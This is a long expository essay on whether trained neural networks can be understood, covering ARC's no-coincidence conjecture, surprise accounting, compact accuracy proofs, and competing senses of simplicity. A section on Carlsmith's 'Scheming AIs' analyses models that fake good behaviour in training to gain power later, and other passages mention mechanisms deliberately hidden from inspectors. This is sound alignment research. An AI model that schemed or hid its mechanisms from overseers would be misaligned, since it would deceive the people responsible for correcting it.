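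Two earlier attempts at the conjecture failed. In the first, the coincidence was that a circuit always outputs 1. A verifier could check this by trying a few random inputs, without needing an explanation. Ordinary deep random circuits also mostly compute a constant, so the property isn't surprising for them. The second attempt used circuits that never output all zeros. This property couldn't be checked by sampling, but the problem with random circuits remained, so ARC turned to reversible circuits.

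The conjecture is much weaker than NP = coNP, a statement in complexity theory, because it allows the verifier to accept some circuits that lack the property. For any logical formula, one can build a circuit that flips its last n bits unless its first n bits satisfy the formula. This circuit has the property exactly when the formula has no solution (ARC's footnote has this the wrong way round). If the verifier never made mistakes, every formula with no solution would have a short, checkable proof of that fact, which is what NP = coNP means.

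The conjecture will be hard to settle either way. ARC thinks that even if it is true, it probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because no proof could rule out a circuit that has the property by luck. Refuting it would also be hard. The conjecture holds if NP = coNP, so a refutation would prove that NP ≠ coNP and therefore that P ≠ NP. A refutation that assumed some cipher is secure would be more attainable.

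ARC has said that it might lose faith in the explainability of neural networks if the computational no-coincidence conjecture turned out to be false. In that case, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) would expect to find inscrutable circuits inside AI models, because they would have evidence that such circuits can be common. Their paper, *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, also treats the conjecture's being true as evidence that rare behaviours leave detectable structure, which would make interpretability feasible.

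Both inferences are weaker than they sound. Even if the conjecture is true and an advice string exists, there may be no efficient way to find it, so obfuscation would still be possible. A refutation would show that every sufficiently selective verifier misses some circuits with the property, but those circuits could be extremely rare, and training might never produce anything like them.

### Wide random networks

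To get a version of the conjecture for neural networks, Dunbar and Aaronson need random networks whose outputs on different inputs are almost independent. Otherwise, a strange pattern in the outputs might not be much of a coincidence.

They show that in very wide networks this depends on the activation function. Let k be the correlation between the signals that two inputs produce in one layer. With weights scaled so that signals neither grow nor shrink, the correlation in the next layer is

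$$C(k) = \frac{\sum_{j\ge 0} a_j^2\, j!\, k^j}{\sum_{j\ge 0} a_j^2\, j!},$$

where the numbers $a_j$ come from writing the activation function as a sum of polynomials of degree 0, 1, 2 and so on. The first of them, $a_0$, is the function's average when its input follows a bell curve. If k = 0, only the $a_0$ term remains on top, so unrelated inputs stay unrelated only if the average is zero. Dunbar and Aaronson prove that, for nonlinear activation functions with a zero average, correlations between inputs that aren't multiples of each other shrink towards zero exponentially with depth. For all others, they approach some positive value.

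ReLU's output is never negative, so its average is above zero. Two inputs with a correlation of 0.5 have a correlation of 0.61 after one ReLU layer and 0.68 after two, and the correlation approaches 1 as layers are added. Subtracting about 0.4 from ReLU's output makes the average zero. The correlation is then 0.43 after one layer and 0.36 after two, and it approaches 0. The S-shaped function tanh already has a zero average. This agrees with the earlier finding that random ReLU networks are biased toward simple functions much more reliably than tanh networks are.

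Dunbar and Aaronson's conjecture concerns random tanh networks with n inputs, each +1 or −1, and n outputs. The coincidence is that no input makes all the outputs negative. They take no position on whether the conjecture is true, but as stated it fails for an uninteresting reason. Each of the $2^n$ inputs has a $2^{-n}$ chance of making every output negative, so we expect one such input on average. If the outputs are close to independent, about 37% of networks have none, so a verifier can't accept all of those networks while rejecting 99% of random networks, as the conjecture requires. Applying the property to only half the outputs fixes this, because we then expect $2^{n/2}$ such inputs, and having none would be an outrageous coincidence.

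Dunbar and Aaronson also acknowledge that their result for networks is weaker than what holds for random reversible circuits. The dependence between outputs is exponentially small in those circuits, but they can show only that it shrinks polynomially in networks, unless the networks are exponentially wide.

### The recipe and the result

In Lillicrap and Kording's version, people can understand only the recipe for a network, which consists of the architecture, the learning rule and the loss function and fits in a few pages of code. Their version includes no formal explanation of the weights. The training data also shape the network, but they are so long that a person who heard every image and label read out still wouldn't grasp them as a whole.

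Lillicrap and Kording value the recipe because someone who understands it can change it to solve a new problem, while the finished weights are of little use outside the task they were trained for. They also doubt that a few summary quantities could replace the details, as temperature and pressure do for a gas. Gas atoms are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas brain cells, Lillicrap and Kording's main interest, may each be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. Similarly, however many rules a Go player writes down, the rules left out still contain a lot about how to play better.

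Their position in 2019 was tentative. They suggested looking for a proof in case people can never understand such networks, and they accepted that a future superhuman AI might understand what people cannot. The latter possibility is close to ARC's view.

The recipe explains why a network exists and why it performs well, but not how it works. For example, the modular-addition network's recipe is short even with the data included, but the circles and frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found in the weights don't appear in it. The example also shows that people can understand learned weights when the task is simple, so Lillicrap and Kording's pessimism depends on how much arbitrary detail a network has to learn from the world.

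### Counting the surprise that remains

If people can't judge an explanation by reading it, they need another way to tell whether it is good. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes a score in bits that adds the surprise in the explanation (how many things in it just happened to be true) to the surprise that remains once the explanation is known.

ARC's example is a circuit with eight yes/no inputs. Its top and bottom halves both receive all eight inputs. Each half has seven AND and OR gates with NOT gates scattered among them, and a final OR gate combines the two halves' outputs. The circuit looks random, but it outputs yes for all 256 combinations of inputs.

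| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 answers is equally likely to be yes or no, so each contributes one bit. An OR gate with random inputs outputs yes three times in four, which reduces the surprise to log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits per answer. The last two patterns together show that the bottom half computes the opposite of the top half, so for any input one of the two outputs yes, and therefore the circuit does too.

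As with the two routes that cancel out, every gate seems to matter until somebody notices how the halves are related. The table also shows how hard it could be to find that relationship step by step. Noticing the NOT gates takes 15 bits and saves barely more than 15, so it becomes worthwhile only with the next step. ARC hopes to find explanations by gradient descent on the total surprise, and a method that takes small steps might stop there.

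Under this score, ARC also counts a lookup table as a good enough explanation if no other explanation has a lower total. The list that assigns postcodes to depots would meet this condition.

### Shorter proofs of a network's accuracy

Proofs offer a stricter way to measure understanding. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random seed, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each transformer had one attention layer with a single head and no MLP layers, and about 8,300 weights. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

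All the copies work in much the same way. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, and then copies whatever it attends to. If the input is 40, 39, 39, 39, the 40 gets a little over half of the attention, which is enough for the model to output it.

Gross and colleagues used this knowledge to design 102 strategies for proving a lower bound on a network's accuracy. Each strategy combines a program that calculates the bound from the weights with a general argument that the bound can never exceed the true accuracy. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. To measure understanding, they counted "unexplained dimensions", roughly the separate quantities that the proof still has to check without using any insight into them.

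| Proof strategy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ | 99.92% |
| Split the network into its separate paths | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ | 95.3% |
| Also use how the paths work | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 70.2% |

The first strategy runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs. The second uses the fact that the order of the numbers hardly matters. It checks only inputs with at most three different numbers and assumes the worst about the rest, which makes it about four million times shorter. The third is another 16 times shorter but guarantees much less. Its guarantee also depends heavily on how it handles the leftover terms, since dropping one refinement cut the guarantee to 34.9% for about the same number of operations.

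The guarantees weaken because a proof must cover the worst case for everything it leaves unexplained. Each part of the network contains some noise with no apparent structure. This noise does little harm in practice, but a proof has to cover the case where it all combines in the most damaging way. Gross and colleagues see this as the main obstacle to compact proofs. They also found suggestive evidence that, among proofs of the same length, those based on a more faithful account of the mechanism give better guarantees.

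These experiments give good evidence that understanding can replace computation, at least in a tiny network. But a shorter proof can need a longer explanation. Trying every input takes the longest to run but is the shortest strategy to write down, while the compact proofs need more pages of argument. The measure of understanding is also not independent of proof length, because a proof with fewer quantities to check will usually be shorter. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi nonetheless recommend the method for scoring the accuracy and simplicity of any explanation of a network's mechanism.

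ARC supported this work but thinks that proofs are too strict for large networks. It prefers to assume that leftover terms have no structure until someone points some out, as mathematicians do when they treat the digits of π as random. When ARC applied this approach to the same transformers, it estimated their accuracy much more closely than the proofs did. But such an estimate can be wrong if people have overlooked some structure, and they are likely to overlook a mechanism that was deliberately hidden.

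### Program length in place of a reader

Rao proves that any explanation simpler than the network's function, measured by program length, must be wrong somewhere. Rao also makes claims about how large the error must be, some of which are too strong. One is that, for nearly every function of n yes/no inputs, any explanation more than about n bits shorter than the full table of outputs gets at least a quarter of the inputs wrong. But an explanation could list three quarters of the table and answer "no" for the rest, which would typically be wrong on only about an eighth of the inputs. Rao's argument does work for explanations up to about 18% as long as the table.

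Rao also concludes that explanations of smooth functions must grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Rao starts from a grid that records one value of the function per cell. With ten cells along each side, two inputs need 100 values and 20 inputs need 10²⁰. This shows how long an explanation might have to be, but it doesn't prove that every smooth function needs one that long. A weighted sum of the inputs, for example, is smooth and has a short program however many inputs there are, as Rao's own estimates for linear models confirm.

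The larger problem with using length to measure an explanation is that length doesn't show whether a person can follow it. Rao treats program length as the minimum mental effort needed to understand a function, and counts every function below some length as interpretable, but offers no tests on people. A cipher with a fixed key has a short program, but nobody can predict its outputs without running it, while any clerk can use the depot list, which has no short program. Rao also defines an explanation as a function that approximates the network's outputs. The nine characters "(a+b)%113" would therefore be a perfect explanation of a network that adds without error, although they leave out everything Nanda and colleagues discovered about how it adds.

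### The case for optimism

Many researchers still hope for explanations that people can follow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, state the assumption behind this hope, which is that networks do not rely heavily on "alien concepts", ideas that nobody could ever translate into human terms. If a network does rely heavily on them, people will not be able to understand it.

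The Principle of Explanatory Optimism is Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conjecture that explanations won't be beyond human understanding. In the strong form, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence whose knowledge falls within some class of complexity. In the weak form, they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the idea to the fact that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other. Perhaps any mind above some threshold can likewise understand any other mind in the same class.

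Ayonrinde and Jaburi give no arguments that the conjecture is true, and they leave it to others to define the class of complexity. The comparison with computers can also mislead, because a person with unlimited time and paper could simulate a network by working through its weights without understanding it. They avoid this problem by assuming the person has good, concise explanations as well as time, memory aids and other tools, but the dispute is about whether concise explanations exist.

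The weak form is easier to believe, but it would be less useful for safety, because someone could understand most of a network's behaviour and miss the rare part that causes harm. ARC looks for explanations that people don't have to understand, largely because it thinks it is unsafe to assume that people will understand the structures that matter for safety. ARC's conjecture and Explanatory Optimism are also separate claims. Every surprising behaviour could have an explanation that an algorithm can check, even if people can follow hardly any of these explanations.

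The record of the large interpretability teams gives some indirect evidence. Anthropic's team spent years trying to explain networks fully by taking them apart and describing how the parts interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) announced that the team was concentrating on safety work that could bring benefits within 6 to 18 months. The team judged that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into text was proving tractable. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, co-written by Neel Nanda, who led the modular-addition study.

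These decisions show that full explanations are hard to get with current methods, not that they don't exist. Anthropic's team also had other reasons to change course. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their written reasoning reveals less, and investigators need to find out quickly what a model was "thinking" when it misbehaved.

The translations fall well short of the explanations that either ARC or the optimists want. A person can learn from them what some of the activity inside a model represents at a given moment, but not how the weights produced it. Anthropic already uses such tools as part of monitoring its deployed models, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

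## How arguments pass from one measure to another

Most evidence about trained networks bears on only one of the three measures. Random draws of the weights give evidence about functions, rounding shows how far the weights compress, and only tests with readers give evidence about explanations. Arguments about whether networks are readable often start from a claim about one measure and end with a conclusion about another. Three of these arguments are common enough to write out line by line, and each needs a further premise that usually goes unstated.

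### From a simple function to readable weights

*An Analogy for Interpretability*, a short online essay, asks why a trained network should be anything other than an incomprehensible mess of facts and heuristics. Its tentative answer is simplicity bias: training penalises large weights, and this steers the network towards being simpler and more general. A commenter also expected interpretability to involve something like low Kolmogorov complexity. Put together, the argument is:

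1. Training favours networks that compute simple, general functions.
2. A network that computes a simple function is not an incomprehensible mess.
3. Therefore people can expect to understand trained networks.

The measure changes at line 2, from function complexity to explanation length. The missing premise is that, among all the weights that compute a given simple function, training picks weights that a person can read. (The essay doesn't say what "simpler" refers to. If it means smaller weights, the argument starts from the weights instead, but it still needs a premise about the reader.)

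The same essay describes a case where the argument fails. A chess program could follow every possible line of play to the end of the game and work backwards to the best move. One paragraph can describe this program in terms almost anybody could understand. No computer could run it, because there are 20 first moves, 400 ways to play the first two moves and 8,902 ways to play the first three, and the number keeps growing exponentially.

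Suppose a network somehow stored the best move for every position. A short program could compute its function, provided a simple rule such as alphabetical order settled ties between equally good moves. Someone who read that program still wouldn't know why any particular move was best, and the stored moves would help even less. In reply to the commenter, the essay's author said the point of the post was that low Kolmogorov complexity does not automatically make a system interpretable.

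Evidence about function complexity can't fill the gap, because it can't tell a readable network from an unreadable one with the same outputs.

### From compressible weights to a short explanation

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin wrote that "comprehension is compression". Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, trace versions of this idea through information theory and machine learning. *Evaluating Explanations* makes the weaker claim that the two are closely linked, so that good explanations compress observations by exploiting regularities in them. Together with the finding that weights compress, this suggests the following argument:

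1. The weights of a trained network compress to far fewer bits than the file that stores them.
2. Compression and comprehension are closely linked.
3. Therefore the network has a short explanation that a person could follow.

The measure changes at line 3, from weight complexity to explanation length. *Evaluating Explanations* says only that good explanations compress, but the argument needs the converse, that compressed descriptions explain. The missing premise is that the compressed weights consist of parts that match concepts the reader already has, and that the reader has time to put them together. Urdshals and colleagues use a definition of compressibility that includes a loss tolerance and a compression scheme but nothing about the reader.

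Queloz and Beckmann give a counterexample from astronomy. Johannes Kepler reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations to three laws. A stenographer could also have shortened Brahe's catalogue by rewriting it in shorthand, but that would not have helped anyone understand the planets better.

RoBERTa, a language model with 335 million weights, provides a similar case. Urdshals and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Aghajanyan and colleagues, who adapted the model to a new task by adjusting only 200 numbers and reached 90% of the performance of the fully adapted model. Those 200 numbers fit on one page, but reading them would not tell anyone how the adapted model does the task, because each number shifts a great many weights at once.

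Queloz and Beckmann argue that compression is a by-product of understanding, not understanding itself. In their account, to understand something is to have a mental model of how its parts relate. Such a model makes good predictions, and whatever it can predict doesn't need to be stored separately. People also need to show others that they understand, and to teach them, which favours a few principles that are easy to state. Training a network only for accurate prediction doesn't favour such principles, so Queloz and Beckmann expect the network to end up with "opaque understanding", which predicts well but is too complicated to read.

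Even so, their formula runs the two measures together. They say that a mind looks for the model M that minimises

$$L(D \mid M) + \lambda L(M),$$

where L(M) is the number of bits needed to describe the model, L(D | M) is the number of further bits needed to describe the data once the model is known, and λ sets how much simplicity counts. They treat a small L(M) as making a model easier to store, use, demonstrate and share. How easy a model is to store does depend on its length in bits, but how easy it is to demonstrate depends on the audience. This does little harm when M is a person's mental model, which is already in a form that person can use. If M is a set of network weights, L(M) could be small while nobody could demonstrate or teach anything from them.

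### From a failed search to a complex network

Pessimists about interpretability make the same kind of mistake in the opposite direction. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) lists methods that disappointed. One was saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a network's decision. They barely changed when researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random numbers. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a second dataset. At DeepMind, a team spent months tracing how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla did one task, and what they found worked less well once the format of the task changed slightly. AI Frontiers calls the returns from interpretability roughly nonexistent and recommends assuming that mechanistic interpretability will not work out.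 Its argument, in outline, is:

1. After more than a decade, researchers have not found short, reliable explanations of large networks.
2. Large networks are therefore too complex to have such explanations.

The argument switches measures at line 2. The claim in line 1 is only that nobody has been able to read the networks so far, while line 2 is about how short an explanation could ever be. The missing premise is that existing methods would probably have found a short explanation if one existed.

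*Deep learning as program synthesis* calls it a leap in logic to conclude from these failures that a network has no short explanation, because absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. But a failed search is evidence of absence if the search had a good chance of succeeding. Suppose we start by giving a network a 50% chance of having a short explanation. If existing methods would find such an explanation 90% of the time, a failure lowers that probability to 9%. If they would find it only 20% of the time, the probability falls to 44%. Some of the failures that AI Frontiers describes came from weak methods, which makes them less informative. For example, a method that gives nearly the same picture for a trained network and a partly random one was unlikely to find a short explanation even if there was one.

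AI Frontiers also argues from size that a paragraph of less than a kilobyte is unlikely to capture the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights take up terabytes. If one could, according to the article, the model could probably be much simpler and orders of magnitude more efficient. This inference from a short explanation to a simpler model is only partly right. A program that replaced the explanation would also have to contain the knowledge readers use to understand it, which could be a lot of what the terabytes store. The program might also be slow, like the chess program, which is only a paragraph long but hopelessly inefficient.

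The AI Frontiers article has a better argument that doesn't depend on failed searches. Much of a network's complexity deals with unusual cases that no simple rule covers, so a compressed account would leave them out. This is a good reason to think that a complete explanation of a large language model would be very long, but it doesn't rule out a short account of one behaviour, or of how the network usually does a task. The article also recommends looking for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, which assumes that useful short descriptions exist at that level.

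Other people might conclude from the same failures that trained networks are obfuscated, which would mean that a short account of them exists. AI Frontiers suggests that there is probably none. These conclusions contradict each other, so the failures can't establish either without further evidence.

### Why the step is easy to miss

Arguments pass from one measure to another partly because people use "simple" for all three. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* criticises the notion of simplicity in "simplicity bias" as vague. To make it precise, the paper builds datasets in which several input features predict the answer, some of them simpler than others. Networks sometimes relied entirely on the simplest feature, even when a more complex one predicted the answer better. The result is clear because the paper uses "simple" to describe features of the data. A reader could easily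 summarise it as "networks prefer simple solutions", which sounds like a claim about the weights or about how easy the network is to understand.

Theories of ideal learning also contribute to the confusion. In Solomonoff induction, a hypothesis is simple if a short program produces it, and the learner's search always includes that program. But a network trained by gradient descent may compute a function that a short program could produce, even though its weights do nothing resembling that program.

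People also assume that one-way implications hold in both directions. If a network has a short explanation, its function is simple, up to constants, but a network that computes a simple function may have no short explanation. Likewise, a function that takes up a large share of weight space is simple, but a simple function may take up only a small share.

The most understandable reason for carrying an argument from one measure to another is that the three often go together. They were all low for modular addition, and they are all high when the labels are random, because the program, the weights and the explanation must then each contain the list of labels. Published explanations also favour networks trained on tidy tasks, because researchers are more likely to publish when they have succeeded in explaining a network.

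A correlation across tasks is weak evidence of a correlation among networks that all do the same task. In a primary school, taller children tend to read better because older children are both taller and better at reading. Within a single class, where the children are about the same age, height is a poor guide to who reads well.

### One argument under three senses of simplicity

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates the senses of simplicity more carefully than most authors do. The report is about schemers, models that behave well during training as part of a plan to gain power later. One argument for expecting schemers is that many different goals could motivate scheming, so training can produce whichever of these is simplest. Far fewer goals match what the developers intended, so if training favours simplicity, it should favour schemers. The strength of this argument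 depends on what "simple" means.

Carlsmith uses the term "re-writing simplicity" for the length of the program we would get by rewriting the network's algorithm in a language such as Python. This is close to function complexity, except that the program has to follow the network's own algorithm, not just give the same outputs. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger uses this notion in a simplified analysis. He adds up the complexity of a model's picture of the world, its procedure for pursuing goals and the goal itself, and assumes that only the goal differs between models. If the intended goal is something like "act in accordance with human values", it might take a lot of code to write out, and a schemer with a simpler goal would seem to have a large advantage.

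Parameter simplicity measures roughly how many weights the network uses to encode the algorithm, so it is related to weight complexity. Carlsmith finds it easier to see why training would favour this kind of simplicity, because an algorithm that uses fewer weights leaves more free for other tasks that earn reward. It also allows a rough estimate of the schemer's advantage. Suppose a model with a trillion weights uses at most 1% of them to represent at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million weights on average, so a schemer that did without the concept of honesty would save about a millionth of the model's weights.

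A schemer still has to understand what its developers want in order to fake it, so the concept is already in the model. The only addition needed is whatever turns the concept into a goal, such as a pointer to it. With 2⁵⁰ concepts to choose from, about a thousand trillion, a pointer needs no more than 50 bits on average. At one weight per bit, the schemer saves at most about 50 weights, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-weight model. Schemers may also need extra weights for reasoning about when to behave and when to defect, which could cancel the saving.

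The same pointer works in rewritten code, so the large advantage under re-writing simplicity disappears as well. It also becomes unclear which goal is simpler, because changing the programming language can change a program's length by far more than 50 bits. A schemer's program could be the shorter one in Python and the longer one in another language. Carlsmith worries about this dependence on the language but leaves open how much it matters here.

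A hypothesis has what Carlsmith calls trivial simplicity if it was likely to begin with. When everyone in a town is equally likely to be the murderer, "the murderer is a man" is simpler than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" because it covers more people. Calling schemers simple in this sense means that a randomly chosen model that does well in training is likely to be one. That is the conclusion the argument was supposed to support, so calling schemers simple gives no evidence for it. This use of "simple" also confuses the group with its members, because a large group can consist entirely of complicated individuals.

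Trivial simplicity also turns up in more technical work. The volume formula of Urdshals and colleagues gives shorter codes to whatever takes up more of weight space, so a short code and a high probability under random weights are the same thing by construction. They acknowledge that this is simplicity according to the architecture's own bias. They avoid triviality by comparing a volume-based estimate with how far the weights can be rounded, which is measured independently of volume. Carlsmith suspects that the bound on a function's share of weight space is nearly trivial for the same reason, because any probability distribution makes its own likely outcomes easy to encode. Experiments that use Lempel-Ziv complexity seem more substantial to Carlsmith, and rightly so, since that measure is defined without reference to the weights.

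None of the three senses is explanation length, because none of them involves a reader. A goal that takes up 50 of a trillion weights is extremely simple to encode, but it isn't necessarily easy to find. Anyone who concluded that inspectors would soon spot schemers because schemers have simple goals would be switching measures, as the essay that relied on simplicity bias did.

Carlsmith also mentions a view, "simplicity realism", that would make such jumps between measures less serious. It holds that there is one objective kind of simplicity, which all the different measures track imperfectly. Carlsmith says this may have some merit but does not assume it. Even if it is true, the measures can still disagree, so a network could be simple to write down and very hard to follow.

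### What would license the step

Gauderis and colleagues try to state when compressing a network really does give a shorter explanation. They treat interpretation as sending a message. To tell somebody exactly what a network does, we can send an explanation and then whatever corrections are needed to make it match the network:

$$L(\text{network}) = L(\text{explanation}) + L(\text{network} \mid \text{explanation}).$$

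Gauderis and colleagues call the first term on the right complexity and the second faithfulness, although a large second term means an unfaithful explanation. Scientists who fit a theory to noisy data usually minimise the sum of the two. An interpreter has the actual network and doesn't have to guess what is noise, so Gauderis and colleagues set a limit on the error and look for the least complex explanation within it. The limit applies to every part of the network that the explanation covers. "This part computes a mathematical function" is true of any part but doesn't meet the limit, because nobody could reconstruct the part from it.

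Because that complexity depends partly on the reader, they replace it with an upper limit that has two components:

$$L(\text{explanation}) \le L_{\text{rep}} + L_{\text{int}}.$$

L_rep is the number of bits needed to describe the network's parts and how they connect, and L_int is the cost of linking those parts to the reader's concepts. A "compressive refinement" divides the network into different parts so that L_rep falls while the outputs stay the same. The parsimony criterion says that the refined version M′ is at least as good as the original M when

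$$L_{\text{rep}}(M) - L_{\text{rep}}(M') \ge L_{\text{int}}(M') - L_{\text{int}}(M).$$

In words, the saving in description must at least cover any increase in the difficulty of understanding the parts.

The example is a small classifier that takes 64 numbers and scores two possible animals and two possible colours. Each weight counts as 8 bits, and each part or connection in the diagram counts as 16.

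| How the classifier is divided | Bits for the diagram | Bits for the weights | L_rep |
|---|---|---|---|
| One table from all inputs to all scores | 48 | 2,048 | 2,096 |
| A shared stage feeds both the animal part and the colour part | 160 | 1,664 | 1,824 |
| The colour part no longer uses the shared stage | 144 | 1,600 | 1,744 |

Removing the unneeded connection saves 80 bits and separates the two jobs, which presumably also makes the classifier easier to understand. Gauderis and colleagues apply the criterion only to this last change. The shared stage saved 272 bits compared with the single table, but it introduced four intermediate numbers that a reader has to make sense of, and these could easily add more complexity than the stage removed. We can't tell from the table of bits whether they did, because nobody measured L_int.

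The criterion is simple arithmetic, because a sum doesn't rise if one part falls by at least as much as the other rises, but it is useful because it makes the missing premise explicit. To guarantee that the premise holds, Gauderis and colleagues require a "comonotonic" code, in which any version with a shorter description is also no harder to connect to the reader's concepts. In practice, this means giving short codes to the kinds of structure that people are expected to understand, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. Every compressive refinement then meets the criterion. This lowers the upper limit on the explanation's length, but not necessarily the length of the shortest explanation, which may already have been well below that limit.

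Gauderis and colleagues say their proofs don't assume that people can understand what networks learn. If people can't, they say, the absence of a successful refinement will show it. This is true if no such refinement exists, but a researcher can observe only that a search didn't find one. Concluding from a failed search that the network has no simpler interpretation would repeat the pessimist's mistake.

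They also try to show that the search is feasible, using a theorem that networks of moderate size can approximate any function built from a moderate number of small pieces. The theorem covers every function that a computer can calculate efficiently, including encryption, which is made of easily described pieces but designed to be hard to unravel as a whole. So a compact diagram may exist even when nobody has a practical way to find it.

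The paper also acknowledges in its closing remarks that standard measures of complexity are a poor model of human readers, because they are defined for a reader with unlimited computing power. Such a reader could recover the short account of an obfuscated network too, so these measures can't distinguish obfuscated networks from readable ones. Gauderis and colleagues suggest replacing them with epiplexity, a recent measure designed for observers with limited computing power.

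Like L_rep, the parameter descriptions in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* are only a proxy. Researchers could test how good such proxies are by dividing the same network into parts in several ways, giving each version to different people, and checking whether the people given shorter descriptions better predict what the network does on new inputs.

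## Whether training picks readable weights among those with the same outputs

The argument that a network is readable if its function is simple lacked the premise that training picks weights a person can read from among all those that compute the function. Testing this premise requires networks with the same outputs but different weights. Linear networks are the easiest to start with, because algebra gives every setting of the weights that computes a given function.

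### Linear networks

A linear network has no activation function, so each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. With two layers, the output is $W_2W_1x$ and the hidden layer is $W_1x$. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) uses these networks to separate what a network computes from how it represents its inputs in the hidden layer. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ changes the hidden layer but not the output, because $Q^{-1}$ cancels $Q$.

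Take the function that turns two numbers a and b into 2a and b. Here are two networks that compute it:

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\; W_2=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \qquad\text{and}\qquad W_1'=\begin{pmatrix}3&2\\4&3\end{pmatrix},\; W_2'=\begin{pmatrix}6&-4\\-4&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

For a = 5 and b = 1, the hidden units of the left-hand network hold 5 and 1, and the outputs are 10 and 1. The hidden units of the right-hand network hold 17 and 23, and the outputs are 6 × 17 − 4 × 23 = 10 and −4 × 17 + 3 × 23 = 1. The two networks also give the same outputs for every other input. The left-hand network is easy to read, but the right-hand one is harder because each hidden unit mixes both inputs and each output is a small difference between large numbers.

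Networks with the same outputs can have almost any arrangement of points in their hidden layer. Braun and colleagues trained networks to place items in a family tree of categories, then picked weights that give perfect outputs but arrange the hidden-layer points in the shape of an elephant. The shape is unrelated to the task, and nobody could detect it from the outputs.

This freedom shrinks if the weights also have to tolerate small errors. If we add 0.1 to the top-left weight of the first matrix in each example, the left-hand network gives 11 and 1, which is a little off, but the right-hand one gives 13 and −1. Braun and colleagues show that the weights with the smallest sum of squares tolerate such errors best. In networks with those weights, the training data completely determine how similar any two inputs look in the hidden layer, so the similarities can no longer be made to form an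 elephant. Requiring the network to tolerate noise in its inputs or to be accurate on new data does not have this effect.

Weight decay also favours a small sum of squared weights. The sum is 7 for the left-hand network and 115 for the right-hand one, and the lowest possible for this function is 6. One network that reaches 6 has hidden units √2·a and b. Another has a − 0.71b and a + 0.71b, which is the same hidden layer rotated by 45 degrees. Both have the same sum of squares and the same tolerance of errors, so neither criterion favours the one whose units keep a and b apart. A reader can easily undo the rotation when there are two units, but when there are thousands, finding the right rotation takes most of the effort of understanding the network.

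### What gradient descent adds

Algebra shows which weights give the same outputs, but not which of them training finds. *Learning the identity* (2026) studies a two-layer linear network, $(I+W_2)(I+W_1)x$, that learns to return its input from noisy examples. Leaving both W matrices at zero solves the task, and so does doubling every number in the first layer and halving every number in the second. All such solutions have the same average loss, but stochastic gradient descent reproducibly favours particular ones because taking finite steps based on small, noisy batches of data acts like an extra penalty added to the loss. Which solution has the lowest penalty depends on the noise in the labels and on how the network is parametrised. In deeper versions, the middle layers become rescaled rotations or reflections, which generally mix their inputs.

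*Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) uses the same kind of penalty, which grows with the size of the gradients. It proves that deep linear networks with different architectures, and even different forms of input data, have the same hidden representation, up to rotation and scaling, when loss plus penalty is at its lowest. So gradient descent can select very consistently among weights with equal outputs. But the theorem doesn't determine the rotation, and how readable the network is unit by unit depends on the rotation.

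In ordinary networks, the activation function acts on each neuron separately, so rotating a hidden layer usually changes the outputs. This could make training favor representations that line up with individual neurons. It also makes training much harder to analyze mathematically, and the initial weights may matter more. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) finds that, in ReLU networks with more neurons than they need, the representation training selects depends on those weights.

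### Two networks that draw the same skull

Nobody can list all the weights that give a nonlinear network a particular function, so the evidence has to come from comparing examples. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) made an unusually direct comparison in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. Their networks take a pixel's two coordinates and its distance from the centre, and return the pixel's colour. Running a network on every pixel draws a picture that shows the network's whole function. Each hidden neuron's activity across all pixels can also be drawn as a picture, so a person can look at every step of the computation.

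One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 pictures and chose the ones they liked. An evolutionary algorithm then made altered copies of the networks that generated those pictures, occasionally adding a neuron or a connection. There was no target picture, and users could start from pictures that others had published. One line of descent eventually produced a picture of a skull.

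Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network as a standard layered network without changing what it computes. The layered version has 12 layers but only 24 distinct hidden patterns, because many of its neurons just pass a value on to the next layer. They then replaced its weights with random ones and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull at 256 × 256 pixels. After 100,000 steps, its picture looked identical to the original. The rewriting was necessary because gradient descent got stuck in all three attempts to train the original, irregularly connected network.

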